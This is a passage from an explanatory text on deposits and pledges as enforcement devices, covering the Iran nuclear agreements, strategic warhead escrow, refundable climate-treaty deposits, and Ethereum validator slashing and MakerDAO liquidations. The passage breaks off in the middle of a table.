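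By then Iran had about twice as much uranium as it would send away, and had begun enriching to 20 per cent itself. The United States rejected the declaration, and the Security Council imposed new sanctions on 9 June. A deposit of 1,200 kilograms offered Washington far less reassurance in May than it would have in October, when it would have left Iran with too little uranium for a bomb.

### What each side gave in 2015

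Iran concluded the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It agreed that for fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment centrifuges. It had to dilute any excess or sell it abroad in return for natural uranium.

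On 28 December 2015 a ship left Iran for Russia carrying more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research group in Washington, Iran got rid of 98 per cent of its stock in all and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, two-thirds of the total. American officials estimated that Iran would now need a year to make enough material for a bomb, instead of two or three months.

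The sanctions relief began when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, certified on 16 January 2016 that Iran had taken the agreed steps. As under the Algiers Accords, the reward depended on certification by a neutral party. The EU ended most of its economic sanctions, but the United States promised only to stop applying many of its own. The laws that imposed them stayed in force, and the president suspended the sanctions with waivers that he had to keep renewing.

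Sanctions relief was the pledge for Iran's good behaviour, because Iran would lose it by cheating. Iran would not get back the uranium it had sent to Russia however well it behaved, so the uranium was not a pledge. Sending it away made cheating slower and easier to catch, which reduced the temptation that the threat of renewed sanctions had to outweigh.

Iran's surplus centrifuges were more like a deposit. *Annex 1 Nuclear Related Commitments*, the nuclear annex published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), required Iran to store them in the country under continuous IAEA monitoring and allowed it to remove them only to replace broken ones. Iran could still have broken the seals if the other side cheated.

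The annex guarded against Iranian cheating. A dispute over inspectors' access to a suspicious site could last at most 24 days, and five of the agreement's eight participants could settle it, so Iran could not block an inspection even with China's and Russia's help. If no company would sell Iran fuel for the Tehran reactor, the other governments would supply uranium enriched to 19.75 per cent in batches of about 5 kilograms. They would deliver each batch only after the IAEA had verified that Iran had turned the previous one into fuel or reactor targets. Iran had no comparably strong protection if the United States stopped meeting its obligations.

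### The American withdrawal

On 8 May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the agreement. He objected that its limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

The United States had restored all its sanctions by November. European governments still supported the agreement, but their companies left Iran for fear of losing the American market. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day before the withdrawal to less than half a million in 2019. Iran could not retaliate quickly, because its uranium was in Russia and the 300 kilograms it was permitted to keep were too little for one bomb.

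Iran kept to the limits for another year while it pressed the Europeans to make up for the lost trade. It exceeded the 300-kilogram and 3.67 per cent limits in July 2019 and resumed enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, that November. It enriched uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021, cut back inspections in February and reached 60 per cent in April, and was soon closer to a bomb than before the agreement.

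Leaving the nuclear deal did therefore harm the United States, but the harm came late. Iran crossed the most alarming nuclear thresholds in the last weeks of Trump's first term or after it, and a president considering withdrawal in 2018 could easily discount a danger that his successor would face.

### Giving something up and depositing it

In 2015 Iran could have stored its 11 tonnes of uranium in a warehouse in Kazakhstan instead of selling them. Under such an arrangement, the custodian would have kept the uranium if Iran broke the agreement, and returned it if the United States reimposed sanctions while Iran was complying. The uranium would have been just as far from Iran's centrifuges, but a US withdrawal from the agreement would have brought Iran much closer to a bomb within weeks. Unlike a permanent transfer, which restrains only the former owner, a returnable deposit also gives the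 owner some leverage over the other side.

The failed deposit of 2010 would have worked in this way for the fuel that Iran was expecting.

| Question | Deposit in Turkey, proposed in 2010 | Shipment to Russia, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| What did Iran put at risk? | 1,200 kilograms that it still owned | Nothing, since it had already given up more than 11 tonnes |
| Who held it? | Turkey | Russia, as the new owner |
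| Who would decide that others had broken their promise to Iran? | Iran, in effect, because Turkey had to act on its request | Nobody |
| What would happen then? | Turkey would return the uranium | Iran would have to make more |
| When would Iran get it back? | Only if the fuel did not come | Never |

A deposit in Kazakhstan might not have stopped Trump from leaving the agreement, which he thought was bad. It would have given his opponents in Washington a better argument, but he could have pressed Kazakhstan to keep the uranium or threatened to stop the ship returning it. Kazakhstan would then have had to defy the United States to deliver material for bombs to Iran. If Iran had expected Kazakhstan to give in, it would have seen the deposit as giving its uranium away.

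The more Washington feared the uranium's return to Iran, the better a uranium deposit would restrain it, but the less likely it would be to agree to one. A deposit of money would avoid this problem. Iran could give up its uranium permanently while the United States placed several billion dollars with a third party, and Iran would collect the money if the United States reimposed sanctions without an Iranian breach. That would give Iran the leverage it lacked in 2018, though it is hard to imagine Congress voting for it.

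Ukraine gave up far more than Iran. By June 1996 it had sent Russia about 1,900 strategic warheads that the Soviet Union had left on its territory, though it had never had the codes to fire them. In return it got reactor fuel, American aid and a promise from Britain, Russia and the United States to respect its borders. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine had no deposit to reclaim. A deposit would have been hard to arrange, because Russia was both the natural place to store the warheads and the state most likely to break its word.

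### The automatic return of UN sanctions

The 2015 agreement also had to protect the West against the risk that Russia or China would veto new UN sanctions if Iran cheated. The negotiators solved this with a procedure that diplomats call the snapback. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, any participant could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within thirty days to keep them lifted, so any permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution.

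This made forfeiture very likely after a breach, but it did little to protect Iran if it had complied. A complaint had to go through a few weeks of dispute talks, but nobody had to prove it, and the Council never voted on whether Iran had broken the deal. Iran had warned that it would treat the return of sanctions as a reason to stop meeting its commitments, so the threat, like a threat to kill a hostage, could be carried out only once.

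The United States tried to use the rule in August 2020, two years after leaving the agreement. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members replied that it was no longer a participant, and the attempt failed. Britain, France and Germany remained participants but did not use the rule for years after Iran exceeded the limits, partly because they feared Iran would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

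In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and Iran shut out the inspectors. The power to restore sanctions would expire on 18 October, and on 28 August the three European governments gave notice that they would use it. They offered to postpone the October deadline by up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran reached a partial agreement with the IAEA in Cairo, which the Europeans thought insufficient. On 19 September a Security Council resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed without a veto, getting four of the nine votes it needed. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

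The rule worked as its drafters intended, since Russia and China objected but could not stop it. But it did not bring the inspectors back, and Iran later abandoned the Cairo agreement. American sanctions were already causing most of the economic damage, so Iran had little left to lose. The Europeans were also under pressure to use their threat before it expired, just after an attack had made Iran less willing to admit inspectors.

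### Iran's uranium in late 2026

Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. By the IAEA's usual measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran also had 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. The total was about 45 times the limit set by the 2015 nuclear deal. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in November 2026 IAEA inspectors could not verify where any of it was.

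Much of Iran's most highly enriched uranium may not have moved. In June the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, spoke of a "widespread impression" that it was still near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Trump has said some of it may be under the rubble. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 and has never let the agency inspect. In September 2026 inspectors visited the power station at Bushehr, but no other site. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

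Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). This excuse is convenient but partly valid. If IAEA inspectors find the uranium, their findings may also help the American air force target it, and Washington has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. The Business Times notes that attacks on Iran have twice followed IAEA findings. Iran now expects to lose the uranium if it allows inspections, whether or not it complies with its obligations.

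Russia has been offering to take Iran's uranium stock since June 2025, and President Putin said in October 2026 that the offer still stood, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reports that Russia would process the uranium and might return it to Iran's civilian nuclear plants, and that the United States had rejected the idea by April. Under this plan, Iran would recover some of the uranium's value as fuel but would have no more leverage over the United States than it had in 2018.

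In early November Trump spoke of indirect talks about the uranium. Iran's foreign ministry denied discussing its removal to third countries, according to Sputnik's *Iran Says Not Discussing Removal of Highly Enriched Uranium to Third Countries* (2026). Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, then said that Iran would not remove "a single atom" of it, as RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) reports. A Russian ambassador has since offered to take away some of Iran's spent reactor fuel, according to Life.ru, but that is a different material, and removing it would leave the 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium in place.

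Rezaei's refusal is easy to understand after 2018. The uranium is one of the few things Iran has that the United States badly wants, and Iran would lose that advantage if it shipped it all out at once for relief that Washington could cancel. Iran could instead ship the uranium in batches, each for immediate payment. But the last batches would be the hardest to get, because Iran would then be giving up its remaining protection against new sanctions. Keeping the uranium has not stopped Iran's enemies from bombing the country twice, however.

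### Turner's strategic escrow

Admiral Stansfield Turner, who had run the CIA under President Carter, wanted to move nuclear warheads away from their missiles without waiting for treaties. His model was President Bush's decision in September 1991 to withdraw most of America's short-range nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union soon matched. In *A US Initiative to Cage the Nuclear Genie*, Turner suggested that the United States begin by taking about 1,000 warheads off their launchers, putting them in storage and inviting Russian observers. The observers would count the warheads going in, watch for any that moved and conduct surprise inventories. They could also check the launchers for replacement warheads.

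Turner called this "strategic escrow" and hoped Russia would copy it. Each side could then cut its ready warheads from about 8,000 to 1,000 within a few years. After that, the other nuclear states would join negotiations to put every warhead into storage under international observation. An article in the Los Angeles Times (1999) set the minimum distance between stored warheads and their launchers at 200 miles, and *The Dilemma of Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century* (Turner 2001) set it at 300.

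The name "strategic escrow" is misleading, because each side would keep custody of its own warheads and the observers could only count them. Turner presented this as an advantage, since the United States would run no risk if it could take its warheads back at any time, but it also means that a state would forfeit nothing by doing so.

A state that took its warheads back out of storage would lose the advantage of surprise. Turner (1998), in *A New Nuclear Triad*, expected observers to raise the alarm as soon as warheads left the store, and thought that reassembling the weapons would take three or four days. Diplomats could use that time, and the other side could start reassembling its own weapons. The plan would have secured a modest promise not to attack suddenly. It would also have made it harder for a false alarm or a disobedient officer to start a war, which was Turner's more urgent worry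 about Russia in the 1990s.

### A race to rearm, and hidden warheads

In *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, written at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, Bailey and Barish (1998) argue that the plan would make a crisis more dangerous. Each side would fear that the other could put its warheads back on missiles faster, so both would practise doing so quickly. Once one side began putting them back, the other could not tell whether it meant to stop short of war. If the United States held off for fear of provoking Russia, its stored warheads would deter nobody. A few bombs might also destroy the stored warheads, which would be much harder to destroy if they were spread across hundreds of missiles.

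A race to rearm would probably be uneven. Refitting a Russian SS-18 missile would restore ten warheads, and refitting an American Minuteman III three at most, but the United States could rearm its bombers quickly. Karas (2001), in *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, a study from Sandia National Laboratories, estimates that putting warheads back on large numbers of land-based missiles would take weeks or months, much longer than Turner's three or four days. The longer period would give diplomats more time but also make any difference in speed between the two sides matter more.

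Karas also gives the case for delay. Two gunslingers who have left their guns with the barman can still fetch them and fight, but they have time to consider whether the quarrel is worth dying for. He reports that Bruce Blair, a leading advocate of taking missiles off alert, answers that if both sides keep a few hundred warheads the enemy cannot destroy, the winner of the race gains nothing, because the loser can still retaliate. Turner likewise thought that the prospect of losing a single city would deter any American president.

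Blair's answer is good for the first stage of Turner's plan, when each side still has about 1,000 warheads ready, many of them on submarines that the other cannot find. It fails at the last stage, when every warhead is in a store whose location the enemy knows. As Bailey and Barish say, a submarine without warheads loses its great advantage. Turner would have done better to stop while both sides still had armed submarines at sea.

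Undeclared warheads raise the same problem. Turner admitted that a state could put elaborate fakes into storage, but expected new instruments to detect them. Those instruments would not reveal warheads that the state had never declared. Karas concludes that inspectors would have to check the missiles anyway, and that also watching the stores would add little. Turner's plan did allow some checks on the launchers. Fifty hidden warheads would hardly matter against an enemy with 1,000 ready to fire, but they could decide a war against an enemy with none.

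Bailey and Barish also warn that in a crisis the host would see the observers as "enemy agents" and restrict their access. Restricting access would itself be a sign of danger, but an ambiguous one, because a frightened government might expel the observers as readily as one preparing to attack.

Neither the United States nor Russia adopted the plan. In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, they agreed to reduce their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each by the end of 2012. The treaty let them keep the warheads they removed and did not provide for observers at the storage sites.

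## Refundable deposits in climate agreements

The pledges described so far secured promises between two states or camps, and the injured side could often respond to a breach by withholding something of its own. A climate agreement has nearly two hundred possible parties, and they cannot deny the benefits of a cooler climate to a country that cheats. Economists have therefore designed schemes in which every country first pays into a common fund and gets its money back as it cuts emissions. They have worked out the mathematics in detail and tested the idea in laboratory experiments, but no climate treaty has adopted it.

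### Why countries free-ride

A country that burns less coal bears the whole cost, but the whole world shares the benefit. Its government would rather make no cuts and benefit from other countries' cuts, which economists call free riding. Every state has this reason to cheat, whereas only one did in the mountain pass example, and no world government can fine them.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emissions targets for industrial countries for 2008 to 2012. *Effective climate agreement not likely* (Amundsen, Lie and colleagues, 2014), an article about a research project that Jon Hovi led in Oslo, lists the ways in which countries avoided the cost of meeting such targets. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada ratified it but later withdrew. Developing countries joined without substantial targets, and eastern European countries could meet theirs at no cost because their heavy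 industry had collapsed when communism did. The article adds that some countries with demanding targets might have missed them. The countries that stayed in did comply, some by buying spare permits from others.

A country that missed its target would have faced a weak penalty, which was to make up the excess in the next period with 30 per cent added. The IPCC (2007), the UN's panel of climate scientists, cites two economists who noticed that a country could postpone this forever. Hovi and his colleagues, who propose their own deposit scheme in *A credible compliance enforcement system for the climate regime* (2012), add that the penalties were not legally binding and that nobody would suffer for failing to impose them.

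### The smallest deposit that works

Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, describe a two-stage scheme. In the first stage, each country decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution. If any country refuses, the institution returns all the deposits and each country does as it likes. If they all pay, the second stage begins, and each country gets its deposit back only if it makes its agreed emissions cut.

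Suppose that a country has promised to cut its emissions by c units. Each unit costs it a, and it gains b from every unit that anyone cuts, itself included. If it cuts nothing, it saves ac but loses the bc it would have gained from its own cut. It does not lose the benefit of the other countries' cuts, because they will go on cutting to save their own deposits. Cheating therefore gains it (a − b)c, and the deposit D must be larger than that:

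D > (a − b)c

This is the deterrence condition for a perfect trigger, applied to each country separately. A country that falls slightly short saves less money than one that defaults completely but still loses its whole deposit, so a deposit large enough to prevent total default also prevents small shortfalls.

The following example uses invented figures for four countries that agree to cut 100 units between them. The deposit must be slightly larger than the amount shown.

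| Country | Agreed cut | Cost per unit | Benefit from each unit cut anywhere | Smallest deposit | Gain if all four deliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 10 | 5 | 200 | 100 |
| East | 30 | 8 | 3 | 150 | 60 |
| South | 20 | 6 | 2 | 80 | 80 |
| West | 10 | 9 | 1 | 80 | 10 |

North's emissions cut costs it 400 and saves it 200 in climate damage, so it would gain 200 by cheating. If all four states keep their promises, North's total benefit is 500, which is 100 more than its cut costs. West has to deposit as much as South, although it promises half as much, because cutting emissions is more expensive for West and it cares less about the result.

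North pays its deposit because refusing would cancel the agreement and lose it the 100. The same holds for the others, but only if each expects the rest to pay. If two countries are going to refuse, a third loses nothing by refusing too, so the scheme can also end with nobody paying. A small fee for running the institution makes this worse, since a country that pays in while others refuse would lose the fee.

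As with any pledge held in advance, nobody has to collect a penalty afterwards, and the institution holding the money only has to resist demands to return it. Gerber and Wichardt would also require each country to prove that it had met its commitment, so the institution would not have to prove a breach.

Deposits tie up a lot of money. North needs 200 for its deposit on top of the 400 that its cuts cost. Gerber and Wichardt suggest dividing the work into steps. If North made its cut in ten equal yearly parts, a deposit of 20 would be enough each year, and North could reuse that money the next year. Like the French payments of 1871 to 1873, this works because each step leaves less to cheat on. But each new round of deposits gives every country another chance to refuse.

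Hovi's scheme requires larger deposits than the minimum in the table. Each country starts paying when it ratifies the treaty and adds to its deposit every year until the period for cutting emissions begins. By then, the deposit should equal the full cost of its cuts. This would be 400 for North and 850 for all four countries together, compared with a combined minimum of 510. The larger sum leaves out what a country gains from its own cuts, which provides a margin for error. A country that meets its target gets its whole deposit back with interest, and one that misses it loses some or all of the money.

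A margin would be useful because real monitoring is imperfect. *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system* (McEvoy, 2013) considers this complication, among others. Suppose that a country that cheats has an 80 per cent chance of losing its deposit and an honest country has a 10 per cent chance. West's deposit then has to rise from 80 to about 114, and West can expect to lose about 11 through error even if it complies. It gains only 10 from the agreement, so it refuses, and under Gerber and Wichardt's rule the other three cannot go ahead either. They could keep West in by asking it for a smaller emissions cut.

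### A club that pays by results

The other countries probably would not give up just because one had refused. Gersbach, Hummel and Winkler (2021) object in *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* that the others would do better to make a new agreement without it. They point out that when the United States announced it would leave the Paris Agreement of 2015, almost every other country stayed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments choose their own targets under the agreement and forfeit nothing by missing them, so staying required little of them.

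In the example, though, the objection holds for West. If West stays out, the other three still gain by cutting 90 units between them, and West gets benefits worth 90 without cutting anything, instead of the 10 it would gain by joining. But without North's 40 units, East and West would lose by going ahead, so North has reason to believe that its refusal would end the agreement. The threat to abandon the agreement unless everyone joins is therefore credible to the largest emitters but not to the small ones.

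Gersbach and colleagues propose a refunding club that any group of countries can form. Members pay an initial fee into a fund, which invests it. Each year the fund pays out part of its money. A member's share depends on how much it has cut emissions compared with the other members, weighted to allow for differences between countries. The club sets its members no emissions targets. A member that cuts slightly less than intended saves some money, but gets a smaller refund and suffers a little more climate damage. The refunds are just large enough for these losses to cancel out the saving.

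| Question | Gerber and Wichardt's scheme | Refunding club |
|---|---|---|
| What does the giver put at risk? | A deposit larger than its gain from cheating | An initial fee, and its claim on later refunds |
| Who holds it? | A neutral institution, such as the World Bank | An agency that runs the fund |
| Who decides that the giver broke its promise? | The institution, after the country has offered proof | Nobody, since the agency only measures cuts and applies a formula |
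| What happens then? | The country loses its whole deposit | The country's refund shrinks, and other members get more |
| When does the giver get it back? | When it has made its agreed cut | A part each year, with equal shares of any remainder at the end |

Gersbach and colleagues divided the world into twelve regions and adapted an economic model of climate change. In their model, the world warms by about 3.1 °C if every region acts alone. The best possible agreement limits warming to between 1.7 and 1.8 °C. A club that all twelve regions would find worth joining limits it only to about 2.4 °C, because its members take account of just 27 per cent of the harm they do to one another. If the club required more, at least one region would be better off outside it.

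The fund would need $2.64 trillion at the start. Gersbach and colleagues call this 0.326 per cent of world output in 2015, but by their own yearly figures it is about 3.3 per cent. They seem to have compared the fund with ten years of output, because their model uses ten-year steps. Governments might consider depositing a third of one per cent of a year's income, but ten times as much would be far harder to ask for, even if they get most of it back over the century.

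Poor regions would find it hardest to pay. Africa would pay up to $223 billion to join, about 9 per cent of its yearly output in the model, and receive refunds worth only $115 billion. The United States would pay up to $293 billion, less than 2 per cent of its output, and receive refunds worth $367 billion. Africa would pay so much because climate change hurts it most, so it gains most from other regions' cuts. As Gersbach and colleagues point out, the treaty can lower a poor country's fee without weakening its reason to cut, since that reason comes from future refunds. But in their example the twelve maximum fees add up to exactly the $2.64 trillion required, so Africa could pay less only if some other region paid more than membership was worth to it, or if the club settled for smaller cuts.

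### Laboratory tests

Experiments on these schemes use small groups and simple choices. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, gave four players equal sums and let them contribute to a common pot. Each player received 40 per cent of the total contributed, whether or not he had contributed. If each player starts with 10, all four finish with 10 if they keep their money and 16 if they give it all. If only three give, they finish with 12 each and the fourth finishes with 22. By the formula above, a deposit of slightly more than 6 would remove the temptation to keep the money. Without deposits or penalties, players in such games commonly give around half their money at first and much less by the end.

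This experiment tested whether people would join an institution that forced its members to give everything. It did not test whether deposits would make people keep their promises. Under one rule, the institution needed all four players, and under another it needed only three. In a third treatment, groups tried for four first and could then settle for three. The three-player rule did not produce more institutions, even though one stubborn player could no longer block them. Groups did best overall when they needed all four players or had to try for all four first. A substantial share of the groups that could settle for three did so, which let the fourth player profit at their expense.

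In *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, Cherry and McEvoy (2013) tested the deposits themselves. Players chose whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit, which they got back if they contributed as promised. When the agreement needed every player to join, groups achieved nearly all of the possible gain, which would mean almost 16 each in the four-player game above. When it needed only some of the players, deposits were far less effective and in some cases disrupted cooperation.

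An earlier experiment by McEvoy (2008) also found that voluntary groups were fragile. Members had to pay for their own enforcement, so a group needed more members before joining was worthwhile. They could also break their commitments, and many did. Total contributions were lower than without these conditions, but were significantly higher when a group could form only if everyone joined.

Refundable deposits may increase cooperation even when they are too small to deter cheating. Cherry and McEvoy (2017) found this effect in *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, and also found that deposits kept working when players were unsure how much they would benefit. They think paying in helps people coordinate. Promises not backed by money seem to help less. The economist Marius Alt and his colleagues found that agreed minimum contributions improved cooperation only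 when they were binding. When the minimums were not binding, players who had started out cooperative gave less once they saw others falling short.

These results support the theory, but the best of them depend on a condition that governments cannot copy. In the laboratory, the experimenter enforces the rule that one refusal cancels the agreement, and the remaining players cannot make a new one. Gersbach and colleagues point out that real governments can make a new agreement without the one that refused. There are also many more governments than the four players in the laboratory.

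### Custody and measurement

Gerber and Wichardt suggest the World Bank as a neutral holder, but many governments do not consider it neutral. Radio Free Asia's *World Bank will temporarily host ‘loss and damage’ climate fund despite concerns* reports that when a UN committee designed a fund to help poor countries with damage from climate change, developing countries wanted a new, independent body that would give them more influence and easier access. In November 2023 the committee settled on the World Bank as temporary host. The compromise encouraged all countries to contribute but obliged none, according to The Japan Times (2023). Climate Funds Update (2026) reports that the bank now hosts the fund's secretariat and acts as its trustee for an interim four years.

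That dispute was over money poor countries hoped to receive. They would surely care more about who held their own money. The World Bank is in Washington, and the United States is its largest shareholder. In the model, China would pay up to $576 billion to join the refunding club, but after the freezing of Russia's reserves, it would be very unlikely to leave that much where the American government could freeze it.

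The holder would also need reliable figures for emissions. Hovi said in 2014 that China would not accept international monitoring. The Paris Agreement has since required all its members to report their emissions and let experts review the reports, though its compliance committee cannot punish anyone. Outsiders can check carbon dioxide from fossil fuels fairly well against records of fuel production and trade. Emissions from forests, farms and leaking gas pipes are harder to check. If each country must prove that it made the cuts it promised, a poor country with weak statistics could lose its deposit even after making them all.

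The refunding club pays countries for cutting emissions below what they would otherwise have emitted. Nobody can observe that figure, and every government has a reason to exaggerate it. Gersbach and colleagues assume that everyone knows these figures in advance, which they admit is a bold assumption. An emissions target is easier to check, but a country can meet it by luck. Under Hovi's scheme, the eastern European countries would have got their deposits back with interest because their factories had closed.

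### Borrowed deposits

Countries short of cash could borrow their deposits. If they borrowed from the fund itself, no money would need to change hands at the start, but Gersbach and colleagues note that a country might then stop cutting emissions and refuse to repay. It would lose only its future refunds, and the loan might cancel most of those anyway. The deposit would then be just another promise, much like Iran's promise to refill the Security Account. Borrowing from private lenders keeps real money at risk, but a heavily indebted country would pay more interest on the loan than the fund earned on the deposit.

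Richer countries could pay the fees of poorer ones instead. A poor country would still have a reason to cut its emissions, because it would lose the refund if it didn't, no matter who had paid the fee. This would be foreign aid that depends on results, and rich countries would not get the money back. Gersbach and colleagues note that the Green Climate Fund, the existing body most like their club, already has trouble collecting what governments pledge. The fund's board also chooses projects only after the money has come in, whereas club members would know the refund formula before they paid.

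### Countries that will not pay in

A deposit binds only a country that has agreed to make it. Under the Kyoto Protocol, deposits could have discouraged countries from missing their targets or leaving, but not from other forms of free riding. Canada is the best case for them. When its government announced in 2011 that it would leave, it said that staying would cost about $14 billion, and forfeiting a deposit of that size would have cancelled the saving. But the earlier government that ratified the protocol in 2002 might not have done so if it had had to hand over billions. Deposits would have had no effect on the United States, which never joined, or on the countries that joined with easy targets or none. They might also have encouraged governments to demand easier targets, since a country that promises less can deposit less.

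UN climate talks proceed by consensus, so any government that dislikes deposits can block them. In 2014 Hovi expected the United States to favour strong enforcement and China to oppose it on principle. The United States has since left the Paris Agreement twice, most recently in January 2026, so its support looks doubtful too. A smaller group could still go ahead. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* argues that some coalition should always be able to agree on penalties for members that break their commitments. Penalties for countries that refuse to join, such as tariffs, would be direct coercion, and they are less likely, partly because governments see them as less legitimate.

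Gersbach and colleagues hope that ten to twenty of the largest emitters will start a club and agree to abandon it if any of them defects. The example of North suggests that large emitters could take that threat seriously, but only if they wanted the agreement. Suppose that a new government in North thinks climate change is less harmful and values each unit of cuts at 3 instead of 5. The deposit needed to hold North to its promise rises from 200 to 280, but North will not pay any deposit because its gain of 100 from the agreement has become a loss of 100.

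## Collateral that computer code can confiscate

A climate fund would need a custodian that China, the United States and everyone else trusted, and governments have not found one. Some programmers think software could serve as the custodian. They write programs that hold deposits and return or confiscate them under fixed rules, without a banker or judge who could be bribed or bullied. People have already put tens of billions of dollars at risk in such programs.

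These programs run on blockchains, which are ledgers of payments and balances. Thousands of computers keep identical copies of each ledger and add new entries in batches called blocks. Nobody is in charge, so the computers need a rule for agreeing on the next block. The main danger is that a dishonest group will pay for something and then get the network to accept a different version of the ledger, in which the group still has its money.

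### The validator's deposit

Since 2022, Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, has relied on deposits to prevent this. Anyone can become a validator and help run the ledger by depositing at least 32 ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency. Validators propose blocks, vote on one another's blocks and earn interest. Under the current rules, in Ethereum's *Electra*, up to 2,048 ETH counts per validator. According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026), deposits at the end of September 2026 made up more than a third of all the ether in existence.

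According to eth2book's *Slashing*, a handbook chapter by Benjamin Edgington, a validator must not contradict itself by proposing two different blocks for the same place in the ledger, casting two different votes for the same checkpoint, or casting a vote whose range encloses that of another of its votes. Any of these could help create two rival ledgers. Validators sign every message with a secret key, so two contradictory messages signed with the same key prove the offence.

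Anyone who notices such a pair can send it to the other validators. The next one to propose a block can include the pair as proof, and the others' computers check the signatures. The network then expels the offender and takes part of its deposit, a penalty programmers call slashing. The proposer earns 1/4,096 of the offender's deposit, or about 0.008 ETH on a deposit of 32 ETH. The finder gets no separate reward, because the proposer could copy the finder's report and claim that reward too. According to eth2book, volunteers have been enough so far, since only one person has to be watching. But Ethereum's early records contained a few offences that nobody had reported.

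Apart from that small reward, the network destroys the money it takes, so nobody can get rich by framing honest validators. But the victims of an attack get nothing.

### How the penalty grows

An offender immediately loses 1/4,096 of its deposit. The initial penalty used to be 1/32, or 1 ETH on a deposit of 32 ETH, according to *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251*. At that rate, an offender with a deposit of 2,048 ETH would have lost 64 ETH for one mistake, so Ethereum's developers cut the penalty in 2025 when they allowed deposits that large.

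A second penalty follows 18 days later. It depends on how many other validators offended at about the same time:

second penalty = B × 3S/T, but never more than B

Here B is the offender's deposit, S is the total deposits of all validators slashed in the 18 days before and after the offence, and T is the total of all deposits. The offender also pays for 36 days of missed votes, which costs about 0.05 ETH at the present level of deposits. With T at 43.8 million ETH, a validator with 32 ETH would lose roughly this much altogether:

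| Who offends within the period | Loss on a deposit of 32 ETH |
|---|---|
| This validator alone | 0.06 ETH |
| Validators with 1 per cent of all deposits | 1 ETH |
| Validators with 10 per cent | 9.7 ETH |
| Validators with a third or more | 32 ETH |

A block becomes final once validators with two-thirds of the deposits have voted for it. Two rival blocks can therefore both become final only if validators with at least a third of the deposits have voted for both, which is why the penalty reaches its maximum at a third. Such an attack would cost the attackers at least 14.6 million ETH.

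The formula treats the number of offenders as evidence of intent, because an attack needs many validators, whereas an accident usually affects one operator. The network slashed 525 validators between 2020 and about September 2025, according to data in CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing*. Unlock-bc gives a slightly lower figure, fewer than 500 out of 1.2 million. Nearly all of them seem to have been slashed because their operators were careless rather than dishonest. Typically, an operator ran the same validator on two machines, which then sent conflicting messages. In September 2025 the network slashed 39 validators after one company made an error during maintenance and another accidentally duplicated its validators while moving them.

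These cases are weak evidence that deposits deter attackers, since nobody knows how many people would have attacked if no deposit had been required. They do show that the code can confiscate deposits as designed, including from people who meant no harm. A state that pledged billions would want a similarly light penalty for an isolated mistake by a radar crew or a customs office.

A more serious weakness of the trigger is that someone must enter the proof in the ledger before the offender withdraws its money, and the offenders may help decide what goes in. *Too Late to Slash* (2026), a paper on how validators might coordinate double-signing without risking their deposits, points out that the network can slash a validator in one version of the ledger but not in another. If the attackers' version prevails, they may keep their entire deposits.

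### Loans that code calls in

Code also enforces loans. MakerDAO, a lending program on Ethereum, made loans in dai, a digital currency meant to be worth one dollar. In March 2020 a borrower had to put up ether worth at least 150 per cent of the loan as collateral. If the ether's value fell below that level, anyone could start a liquidation, an automatic auction of the collateral. The auction was supposed to sell just enough ether to repay the loan and a 13 per cent fee, and return the rest to the borrower.

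The program can sell the collateral before the borrower breaks any promise. It sells early because a borrower whose collateral is worth less than the loan would do better to abandon the collateral and keep the money.

On 12 March 2020, as markets fell over fears about the pandemic, ether lost more than 40 per cent of its value in a day. So many people tried to trade that Ethereum could not keep up, and users had to offer much higher fees to get a transaction through. Most of the bidders in Maker's auctions were automatic programs. Some offered fees that were now too low, so their bids never arrived, and others ran out of dai. An auction closed if nobody beat the latest bid within ten minutes. A few bidders noticed that they had no competition, bid zero and collected ether worth about $8 million.

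Suppose that a borrower owed 5,000 dai on 50 ETH when ether stood at $130, so that the collateral was worth $6,500.

| | Sale at the market price | Sale for nothing |
|---|---|---|
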